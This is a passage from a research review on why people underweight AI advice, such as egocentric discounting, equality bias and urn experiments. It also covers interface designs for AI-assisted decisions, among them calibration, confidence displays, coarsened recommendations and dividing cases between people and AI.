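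*Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment designed to separate possible reasons why people favour their own answers. Ninety-nine people estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers next to another participant's and could change their own. On one question, the researchers presented a made-up number as the person's own answer and the person's real answer as the other participant's. For example, someone who had answered 65 years saw 76 as her own answer and 65 as the other participant's. About three quarters of the participants said they had not noticed the change.

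In all four of the team's experiments, people leaned towards the number labelled as their own. If people favour an answer because they remember their reasons for it, this person should have gone back to 65. People could have invented new reasons for the number labelled as theirs, but time pressure, which should make that harder, did not reduce the effect.

Remembered reasons cannot fully explain why people favour their own guesses, at least about life expectancy. Reasons may matter more for images, because a radiologist can look again at a shadow on a scan.

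### Misjudging who is better

People may also misjudge how their own skill compares with the adviser's. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes a study by Mahmoodi and colleagues in which 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs. On each of 256 trials, a faint target appeared in one of two displays, and each man said which display it was in and how confident he was. When a pair disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide for both.

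The better member of a pair was right in about 70% of disagreements, yet sided with his partner more than 40% of the time. The weaker member sided with the better one only about half the time. Both men acted as if their skill levels were closer than they were, which the researchers call equality bias. This bias persisted when the men could see how well each was doing, when they could earn money for correct decisions, and when the researchers secretly made the weaker member's task harder.

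According to Medical Xpress, the better member should logically have given way 30% of the time, but that is probability matching, which means giving way as often as his partner was right. He should never have given way unless he could tell, for example from a difference in confidence, which disagreements his partner was right about.

Equality bias differs from egocentric discounting because the better members gave their partners too much weight. If the same bias applies to AI, people who are worse than the AI will use it too little and people who are better will use it too much. The weaker men's rate of about one half matches the coin-flip strategy, which came closest to describing people who searched luggage with an aid.

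Some of the suggested causes would not apply if the partner were a machine. Bahador Bahrami, the study's senior author, suggests that people want to share responsibility and that weaker members want to feel included. *Making better decisions in groups* adds the wish to avoid conflict. The NOMIS Foundation's *Brain activity differentiates between types of social influence* describes a study by Mahmoodi that supports this distinction between human and machine partners. Participants went along with a partner more if the partner had gone along with them, but only when they thought the partner was human.

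Equality bias is not inevitable between people either. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, pairs let the more reliable member dominate when they negotiated immediately, without first deciding privately.

People probably neglect AI advice on some tasks partly because they overestimate their own skill. The people judging whether accounts were true rated themselves slightly above an AI that was far better than they were. But Trouche and colleagues cite work by Soll and Mannes in which people still discounted advice after the analysis accounted for their inflated view of themselves. The volunteers in the dot experiments also knew that the aid was right 93% of the time and saw their own mistakes on every trial.

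### When the adviser has the better view

In *Seeing Things Differently*, Kumar, Tham and Steyvers (2025) made the difference in evidence visible. They showed people pictures of jars filled with spheres, discs or cylinders and asked how many objects each jar held. The best angle for counting depends on the shape of the objects. For example, a side view is best for discs, while a view from above is best for cylinders. In a preliminary experiment, 200 people were good at choosing the more useful of two views.

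In the main experiment, 275 people estimated the number of objects from one angle. They then saw an adviser's estimate, along with an empty jar showing the adviser's viewing angle. After that, they could revise their own estimate. The researchers told 200 of them that the adviser was a person and the other 75 that it was an AI, but all of the advice came from people.

Participants gave the advice more weight when the adviser had the better view, so they understood that its evidence was stronger. They still gave it less weight than the researchers' ideal. The average weight on advice was 0.38 or 0.39 for the supposed human, depending on the objects, and 0.46 to 0.49 for the supposed AI.

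The researchers used hindsight to calculate the ideal weight on the adviser's estimate. For each jar, they found the weight between 0 and 1 that would have brought the person closest to the true number, then averaged the results. This average is less extreme than the best weight someone could choose in advance. If the adviser's typical error is half the participant's and their errors are independent, the best fixed weight is 0.80, but the hindsight average is about 0.66. The comparison therefore probably understates how much participants neglected advisers who had a better view, and it may show neglect where there was none when the participant had the better view.

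People may do better when they and their adviser look at the same scene. In *Perceptual judgments made better by indirect interactions*, two people viewed a scene from complementary viewpoints and took turns revising their judgements of a location after seeing each other's. They became as accurate as one person who could switch between both viewpoints.

### Distrust of what others say

*Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviewed experiments in which adults had both their own information and information from other people. The experiments used five kinds of task, from estimating quantities to designing virtual arrowheads. In 45 studies (49 including ambiguous cases), participants gave other people's information too little weight. Only three publications (five including ambiguous cases) showed the opposite bias or none.

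These counts show that the habit is widespread, but not how common it is, because the researchers left out some studies that didn't mention the habit, even though they could have detected it. People in Japan, China and some herding societies also discount what others tell them, so Western individualism can't be the main cause.

Trouche and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation, which they call vigilant conservatism. Human senses evolved to give people reliable information, while other people may mislead them to serve their own interests. Favouring one's own view by default protects against manipulation, and people can give advice more weight when the adviser has proven expertise or good arguments.

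In *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*, Watson and Morgan found that people's answers influenced a second player least when the two were competing. Advice was also least honest then, so the second player had good reason to be wary.

Morin and colleagues doubt that vigilance against manipulation fully explains why people favour their own perception. In most of the experiments they reviewed, participants saw another person's answer with no sign that the person had meant to persuade anyone. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow a predecessor's deliberate advice than to copy the predecessor's actions, although only the advice could have been an attempt to manipulate them.

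The review also considers the argument that copying saves effort but works only while enough other people gather information first-hand. As the number of copiers grows, the information they copy goes out of date, so evolution should produce a mixture of gatherers and copiers. This could explain why individuals differ so much, but not why so few people copy in experiments where most would gain by copying more. It also gives no reason to discount a classifier that analyses each X-ray afresh.

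In *Not Learning from Others*, Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026) removed nearly every reason to distrust a partner's evidence. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red after seeing two sets of random draws. Sometimes they made both sets themselves, and sometimes a partner made one. A red ball is equally good evidence whoever draws it, so neither skill nor hidden reasons should matter.

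In the first experiment, 500 people in Chennai, India, drew balls from an urn and learned what their partner had drawn, either by talking to the partner or from the experimenter. Their guesses responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own after a conversation, and 87% less when the experimenter reported the draws. In a second experiment, people sat beside their partner and watched the balls being drawn, and their guesses still responded 41% less to their partner's draws than to their own.

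The gap was smaller, at 17%, among 4,489 people in an online version, and doubling the stakes did not reduce it. Most participants were unaware of it. The 77% who said they had treated both sets of draws the same still responded 15% less to their partner's draws than to their own.

In the online version, participants normally clicked a button to make their own draws. When the draws labelled as theirs appeared without a click, the gap fell to 4%, which is small enough to be due to chance. People may give evidence more weight when they have done something to obtain it. A radiologist could therefore give more weight to what she sees in an X-ray than to an AI's confidence score, because she searches the X-ray herself but only receives the score. However, nobody in these experiments used an AI.

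Morin and colleagues had argued against this kind of explanation because people in older urn experiments discounted others' guesses even though they had done nothing to obtain either their own information or those guesses. But participants couldn't see the draws behind the guesses, so they could have doubted the others' reasoning. The newer experiments ruled out this possibility.

How much people discount another person's information also depends on their relationship. *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2021) found that women gave their husbands' information as much weight as their own, while men gave their wives' information less than half the weight they gave their own. Both men and women heavily discounted information from strangers they were paired with.

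### Caution about any new evidence

People may favour their own perception because they revise all their beliefs too cautiously, whatever the source of the evidence. In work that Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel discuss, Edwards showed people random draws of poker chips and asked them to update their beliefs about which bag the chips came from. People needed two to five draws to change their minds as much as they should have after one.

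General caution may explain why people are slow to learn how accurate an AI is. It may also explain why people in the dot experiments adjusted their cut-offs too little, which also happens in tasks without an aid.

But caution alone can't explain why people treat their own evidence differently from other people's. Someone cautious about all evidence should underreact equally to her own draws from an urn and to her partner's. Morin and colleagues also report that people in several tasks made nearly the best possible use of feedback on their own choices while neglecting information about other people's choices.

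The order of events in the dot experiments is another problem for the idea that people cling to their first belief. The aid's answer appeared before the image, so this tendency would have led volunteers to give the aid too much weight, but they gave it too little. They may still have been slow to shift their cut-off, because that habit doesn't depend on which evidence comes first.

The face experiment by Kovach and colleagues also counts against uniform caution, because advice moved people most when it contradicted a view they had been nearly certain of. A partial-adjustment rule describes these revisions better, and it includes a weight for how far people stick to their first view. According to *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025), this weight can represent either caution about changing one's mind or a lack of trust in the source. A good fit therefore can't show which of the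 two explains the revisions.

### When caution is reasonable

*Context of advice* considers when discounting advice would be the best policy. In everyday life, an adviser may want to mislead you, know less than you do, or have thought less about your problem. You may also misunderstand the advice. None of these risks applies to your own opinion. People who have learned to allow for these risks may keep doing so in an experiment that has removed them. The computer simulations of evolution in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* show that a default preference for one's own information could have arisen in this way, but they don't show that it did.

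Habits of this kind can affect perception even without an adviser. In one experiment in *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination*, 18 of 20 people favoured what they saw when it conflicted with information from another sense, although they were about equally good with either sense alone. People can usually locate things more accurately by sight, and the participants may have been unable to ignore that experience.

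Someone using an AI at work can have better reasons than habit for favouring her own perception. She may have information that the AI lacks, or no way to check whether its scores are calibrated. Suppose a radiologist thinks the AI's 95% is equally likely to mean 95% or only 70%. She should then treat it as 82.5%, which reduces the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.55. Doubt about calibration alone would therefore justify giving the score about half the weight it would get if she fully trusted it. If her own estimate was 30%, combining it with the score should bring her to 67% instead of 89%.

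A doctor also has to answer for her mistakes, but this is a weaker reason for discounting the AI. The consequences of a mistake should affect how probable a disease must be before she acts, not how probable she thinks it is. Responsibility can also make people more willing to take advice. *Context of advice* cites several researchers who think that people take advice partly to share the blame if things go wrong.

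These reasons don't apply to the volunteers judging dots. If their caution was reasonable, it was reasonable only as a habit from elsewhere.

### Comparing the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about a clearer confidence score, payment for accuracy, and human advisers. The table shows the predictions that follow most naturally from each explanation.

| Explanation | Would a clearer score help? | Would payment help? | Would a human adviser fare differently? |
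|---|---|---|---|
| People know only their own reasons | Little, because a number gives no reasons | No | No |
| People misjudge relative skill | Yes, if it shows who is better | Only if they can find out who is better | Yes, if they think one is more skilled |
| People distrust what others tell them | Little, unless they can check it | Little | Yes, worse if motives matter |
| People revise all beliefs too cautiously | Little | Yes, if caution saves effort | No |
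| Caution is reasonable | Yes, if they know it is calibrated | No, because they are already doing their best | Yes, if one has a better record |

Making scores clearer has mostly not helped. The volunteers judging dots did no better with likelihood ratios or confidence ratings than with a number that was hard to interpret. This is evidence against misjudged skill and reasonable doubt as explanations for that task. Pairs of people are a partial exception. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes experiments in which a weaker partner dragged down the better one when the two talked freely, but not when they showed their confidence on a scale supplied by the experimenters. A shared scale may help because people differ in how confident they sound, a problem that an AI's percentage already removes.

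Payment has had little effect in most of these experiments. It didn't remove equality bias, and higher stakes didn't narrow the gap in the urn experiment. Morin and colleagues report that in advice-taking experiments, rewards for accuracy tend to reduce how much people discount advice but don't eliminate the discounting, so lack of effort probably explains part of it.

Studies comparing AI advice with human advice have had mixed results. In a stock-forecasting experiment that *Context of advice* cites, the same advice had less influence when it supposedly came from a statistical model than from a human expert. But dermatologists treated advice from people and from an AI alike, and people estimating the contents of jars gave more weight to advice that supposedly came from an AI. A general dislike of machines therefore can't be the main reason for under-reliance. People in the jar experiment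 may have favoured the AI because they were less suspicious of machines or because they thought machines count better. The researchers didn't measure trust, so they couldn't tell which.

No single explanation fits all of this evidence. Misjudged skill is a plausible explanation where people rarely learn whether they were right, as in lie detection, and distrust is plausible where the adviser has something to gain. For the dot experiments, the best explanation is that people are slow to shift their cut-off. Explaining the results with swapped answers and urn draws also requires a preference for information that people regard as their own. This preference could come from evolution, from long experience of unreliable advice, or from the effort of obtaining the information.

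People's preference for their own perception is hard to test if it can be a habit that continues after the reasons for it have gone, because almost any neglect of advice would then fit. The version based on effort predicts more specifically that people should discount an AI less when they can find the evidence for its answer themselves. This would fit the good results with noisy photographs, where people could look for the object that the AI named.

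## Ways to change how much weight the AI gets

Designers of AI tools can change when the AI's answer appears, what its confidence score represents, what users know about their own accuracy, and which cases reach a person. But a change that makes people accept more of the AI's correct answers often makes them accept more of its mistakes too. Designers can do little about why people favour their own perception.

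### Answering before seeing the advice

Seeing the AI's answer first may pull people's own judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. Asking them to answer first should prevent this. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this with 86 people and a face recognition program that was right on 92.5% of face pairs. Each person judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with the program's answer beside the faces. For another 40, they answered first and saw the program's answer only if it contradicted theirs, in which case they could change their mind.

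People did better with the program than without it, but it made no significant difference whether they saw its advice from the start or only after giving their own answer. They were right on 93.2% of pairs when they answered first and, judging by the error rates in the paper, on 92.3% when they saw the advice from the start. The order also made little difference to the radiologists who saw secretly altered mammogram grades.

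When the program contradicted their first answer, participants switched 43.6% of the time. They switched in 59% of the cases where the program was right and 16% of those where it was wrong. In every 1,000 pairs, they would have disagreed with the program on about 154 and ended up right on 105 of them. They would have been right on 98 if they had always followed the program, but a gap this small could be due to chance.

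Answering first did not protect people from the program's mistakes. On pairs the program got wrong, people were right about 62% of the time when they answered first and 72% when they saw its answer from the start. In about a quarter of the answer-first cases, the participant had already made the same mistake as the program, so its answer gave them no reason to reconsider. The size of the gap is uncertain because the program made only three errors in each set of 40 pairs.

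After each disagreement, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They were more confident when they rejected a wrong answer from the AI than when they accepted a right one. Those who correctly changed their minds were no more confident than those who ended up wrong. Kokje and colleagues see this as scepticism towards the AI among people who have already formed a view. They didn't collect ratings when the advice appeared from the start, so they can't tell whether the timing caused it.

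In two other experiments, people could choose how much of the program's output to see. When 80 people could ask for the program's answer, they did so on 26.5% of pairs. They followed it more readily than when it appeared automatically, but lost some accuracy on pairs where they didn't ask and the program would have been right. Overall accuracy barely changed. In the other experiment, 77 people always saw the program's answer and could ask for its similarity rating. They asked on only 12.6% of pairs, apparently when they already doubted the answer, and then followed the answer less often, even when it was correct.

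### Correcting people's view of themselves

Overconfident people reject good advice because they think they don't need it. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) note that showing people the AI's confidence has had mixed results. They tried instead to make people's confidence in themselves more accurate. Participants predicted incomes, as in the census experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy.

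The researchers first compared three exercises without any AI. In one, people were asked to think about the opposite of their answer. In another, they were asked to think of their answer as a bet. In the third, they got feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Feedback and thinking of the opposite both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but people found thinking of the opposite complicated and mentally tiring.

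In a further study with an AI, people whose confidence had been corrected in this way rejected less of its good advice and made better predictions, but they did not reject more of its bad advice. The method may not be able to do more for overconfident people, because someone who becomes less sure of herself has more reason to accept bad advice as well as good.

An earlier system, described by Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated each user's chance of being right and compared it with the AI's confidence, so users didn't have to make the comparison themselves. Users first made a few income predictions. A program turned each user's predictions into if-then rules, which the user could edit to match their own thinking. The system then applied the rules to similar past cases with known answers, giving more weight to the closest ones, and used the rules' accuracy on those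 cases to estimate the user's chance of being right.

One version of the system displayed both figures. Another adapted the steps of the task, and the third adapted the AI's recommendation, to encourage people to rely on whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. In an experiment with 293 people, all three versions led to better decisions and more appropriate reliance than showing the AI's confidence alone. The improvement in reliance was especially clear when the AI was wrong.

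Some participants doubted the system's estimate of their ability, which made the system less effective. It would also be hard to build for a perceptual task. People can explain that they expect a married manager to earn more than $50,000, but a radiologist may not be able to write down what makes a shadow look like disease. A hospital could instead estimate her ability from her record on similar images, if it had enough images with confirmed diagnoses.

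### Scores that rise in step with a person's confidence

Even someone who judges her own accuracy perfectly may find a calibrated score hard to use. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trace the problem to how the score relates to the person's own confidence. Write Y = 1 for the presence of disease, A for the AI's probability of disease, and H for the radiologist's own. The AI's score is aligned with her confidence if, whenever a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′,

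P(Y = 1 | A = a, H = h) ≤ P(Y = 1 | A = a′, H = h′)

The probability of disease must never fall when the AI's score for disease, the radiologist's own suspicion or both rise. Calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires the score to be right on average across all levels of the radiologist's suspicion.

The table gives an example based on their proof. The AI reports 40%, 50% or 80%, and the radiologist's suspicion is low, medium or high. Six of the nine combinations occur, all equally often, and each of their cells shows how often disease is present.

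| AI's score | Low suspicion | Medium suspicion | High suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | Does not occur | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | Does not occur | Does not occur | 80% |

Each row averages to the AI's score, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. The radiologist's suspicion is also informative, because disease is present in 20%, 50% and 60% of cases as her suspicion rises. But when the AI's score is 50%, disease is likely if her suspicion is medium and unlikely if it is high.

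The radiologist or the AI alone would be right 60% of the time. A radiologist who knew the whole table could reach 80%, but only by diagnosing disease when their suspicion is medium and ruling it out when their suspicion is high, at the same AI score. Without such reversals, a radiologist can reach at most 70%.

Adding log-odds would not help her, because under that rule, too, more suspicion counts as more evidence of disease. The problem could not arise if her evidence and the AI's were independent, because a rise in her suspicion or the AI's confidence would then always make disease more likely. Misalignment is therefore another possible drawback of working from the same image. However, the proof uses a deliberately artificial case, and real tasks should be less extreme.

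The proposed remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the AI would replace its 50% score with 80% when her suspicion is medium and 20% when it is high. She could then reach 80% accuracy by following the score.

To do this, the system needs a measure of her confidence before it displays anything, and past cases with known outcomes at each level of confidence. The new score already includes her opinion, so she would count that opinion twice if she combined the score with her own estimate as though the two were independent.

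Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in real data by reanalysing 15,063 answers to the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues gave to members of the public. The AI's scores were almost perfectly aligned with people's confidence for recognising cities, but less so for paintings, sarcasm and especially incomes. Cities was the only task where people with advice did better than the AI alone. This is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways.

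Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran an experiment, published in 2025 as *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They stated their confidence, saw a calibrated AI's probability of red, and could then change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment between the players' confidence and the AI's by controlling which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile's share of red cards was higher than the AI's probability.

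The largest violation of the condition was 0.20 in this group, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 in two better-aligned groups. Players whose first guess was not the best one for the pile ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups than in this group, but players who started with the best guess kept it 1 or 2 points less often.

The 15-point gap probably overstates what a designer could gain by changing the score, because the groups also saw different cards. In the least aligned group, the cards pushed players towards the AI's number, so the AI contradicted fewer of their wrong guesses.

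Another group provides a fairer test, because its players saw the same kind of cards as the least aligned group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's score using data from 302 other players. The largest violation fell from 0.20 to 0.12. Across all first guesses, players ended up with the best guess about 2 percentage points more often, but the evidence of improvement was weak for those whose first guess was wrong.

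Alignment might help more over time by making it easier to learn how to use an AI. In the card game, players' confidence fell into four levels and the AI had 13 possible scores. Without alignment, a player would have to learn the best response to each of 52 combinations. With it, she would need to learn only four cut-offs in the AI's score, one for each level of her confidence.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, worked out what this is worth. Suppose there are H levels of personal confidence, B possible AI scores and T decisions. Without alignment, the total loss from having to learn can grow at least in proportion to

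√(H × B × T)

With perfect alignment, a suitable method of learning keeps the loss to at most the order of

√(H × T × log T)

A finer scale of AI scores no longer makes learning harder. In simulations based on the card game and the four earlier tasks, methods that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except in the task about incomes. But the learners were algorithms that were given the right answer after every decision. People may learn differently, especially with less feedback.

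### Showing a more extreme number

If people give an AI's evidence too little weight, a designer can compensate by exaggerating the confidence the AI displays. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a model on thousands of interactions to predict how people would use advice, then used it to choose what confidence to display. In four tasks with images, text and tables, making the AI look more confident than it was improved people's final answers, by a measure that combined accuracy and confidence.

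Take the radiologist who puts the chance of disease at 30% when the AI puts it at 95%. If she gives the AI's evidence half weight, she ends at 65% instead of the correct 89%. To bring her to 89%, the screen would have to show twice the log-odds:

displayed score: 2 × 2.94 = 5.89, or 99.7%

her final estimate: 0.5 × 5.89 − 0.85 = 2.10, or 89%

But a colleague with the same first estimate may take the number literally. He would then add the full 5.89 and reach 99.4%. He would also believe that the AI makes about one mistake in 360 such answers, when it makes one in 20. No single adjustment suits both users, because the distortion that corrects the first user's error misleads the colleague.

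The correction could also stop working. Once users have seen the AI make a few mistakes at 99.7% confidence, they may trust it less than if it had reported an accurate 95%. In the experiment with photographs of cities, people who learned that an AI was overconfident rejected more of its correct advice.

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, based their adjustment on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The usual formula is

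perceived probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability and γ sets the strength of the distortion. With γ = 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans, a displayed 90% feels like 79%. For people to perceive 80%, the screen should therefore show about 91%. (The approximation that Nizri and colleagues used gives 94%.)

Tests of the adjustment involved 150 people who saw rain forecasts and 175 who judged loan applications. People's actions, such as cancelling an outdoor activity, followed the calibrated forecasts more closely after the adjustment. Calibration alone made little difference, and neither step changed how much people said they trusted the system.

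The researchers did not report accuracy, so it is unclear whether following the AI more closely made people right more often. More extreme numbers can also raise a correlation because they are more spread out. As a check, one group saw similar numbers paired with random outcomes, and its correlation was lower. But these people had also watched the system fail, which gave them a good reason to ignore it.

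The formula may also describe confidence scores poorly. In Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, new users took a stated 90% to mean about 89%, not the 79% the formula predicts. If most people read high scores correctly but then give them too little weight, a correction for misreading addresses the wrong problem.

### Replacing the number with a recommendation

A designer can influence people by giving them less information instead of a false number. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) told people only whether an AI's probability that a borrower would repay a loan was above a threshold, instead of showing them the probability itself.

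Suppose a loan officer should approve every application that the AI scores above 50%, but she is cautious and approves only those above 65%, so she wrongly rejects the ones in between. Now suppose the screen shows only that a score is above 50%, not the score itself. If 75% of all such loans are repaid, she treats each one as having a 75% chance of repayment. That is above her 65% cutoff, so she approves them all. She has less information, but she no longer wrongly rejects the applications between 50% and 65%.

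The experiment involved 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's probability, and others saw only whether it was above 30%, 50% or 70%. The 50% threshold worked best. People who saw it were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the probability and 6 points more accurate than those who worked alone. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the probability.

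Given a choice, more than half of participants preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the full probability. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal were willing to give up over a third of their bonus for each case to get it.

The experiment favoured simple recommendations because the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so they would have done best by following it every time. The 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap to that ideal, leaving them about 6 points short. An officer who did have information the AI lacked would lose more from seeing only a simple recommendation, because she might reasonably overrule a score of 51% but not one of 99%.

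People also respond differently to the same threshold. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing each specialist's threshold based on past decisions would add another 2.5 points, and that about 45% of specialists would need a threshold other than 50%. These estimates come from a statistical model, and a new experiment would have to confirm them.

### Dividing the cases

The most drastic way to stop people from giving an AI too little weight is to let it decide alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied when this is worthwhile in fact-checking. Untrained participants judged whether statements were true or false using probabilities based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, when the experiment took place.

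The method needs only one curve, V(x), which is how often people are right when they see a calibrated probability of x that a statement is true. An AI deciding alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. It should therefore decide alone whenever

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

Suppose people who see an AI probability of 95% are right 90% of the time. The AI alone would be right 95% of the time, so involving a person lowers accuracy by 5 points. If people who see 60% are right 70% of the time, involving them raises accuracy by 10 points. These accuracy rates already reflect any bias or laziness, so the designer doesn't need to know why people make mistakes to decide when to involve them.

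The curve also shows whether to hide some of the detail in the AI's scores. Suppose the AI gives scores of 50% and 90% equally often, and people are right in 70% of cases at the first score and 86% at the second, for an average of 78%. If a vaguer message makes both kinds of case look like 70%, and people who see 70% are right 75% of the time, the vagueness lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points. Detail helps in this way whenever the curve bends upwards, as it did for the fact-checkers.

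The researchers estimated the curve in one experiment and used it to predict the results of five policies in a second.

| Cases where the AI is confident | Other cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Person sees the probability | Best overall |
| AI decides | Person decides without the AI | Not measurably worse than the best |
| Person sees the probability | Person sees the probability | Best if people must decide everything |
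| Person sees one of three signals | Person sees one of three signals | Not measurably worse than the full probability |
| Person decides without the AI | Person decides without the AI | Clearly worse than seeing the probability |

The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. This matters because people might have behaved differently once the easy cases were gone, which the radiology study did not test. The fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident, but this only slightly affected the quality of their judgements.

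As with the radiologists, most of the benefit came from dividing the cases. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest added almost nothing. When people decided every case, three signals worked about as well as the full scale. This fits the dot experiments, where volunteers gained nothing measurable from a finer rating. The fact-checkers had useful knowledge of their own to combine with the AI's probabilities and, unlike the loan specialists, didn't do better with less detail.

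The fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight for a different reason from the radiologists. Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies, compared them in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*. The fact-checkers responded to the AI's probabilities about as much as they should have but were overconfident in their own information. They sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a statement a 95% chance of being true. The radiologists were about as confident in their own readings as they should have been, but they neglected the AI's.

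Exercises that correct people's self-confidence should therefore help fact-checkers more than radiologists. For radiologists, Moehring suggests training AI systems to focus on information that people are not already using. This would reduce the overlap between the information the AI uses and the information radiologists use, even if it made the AI less accurate alone.

The best division of cases between people and AI also changes as AI improves. In an August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with those of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and recalculated the best policy from the same curve. The new policy still left a substantial share of statements to people, though a far smaller one than before. But it was estimated to be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case alone.
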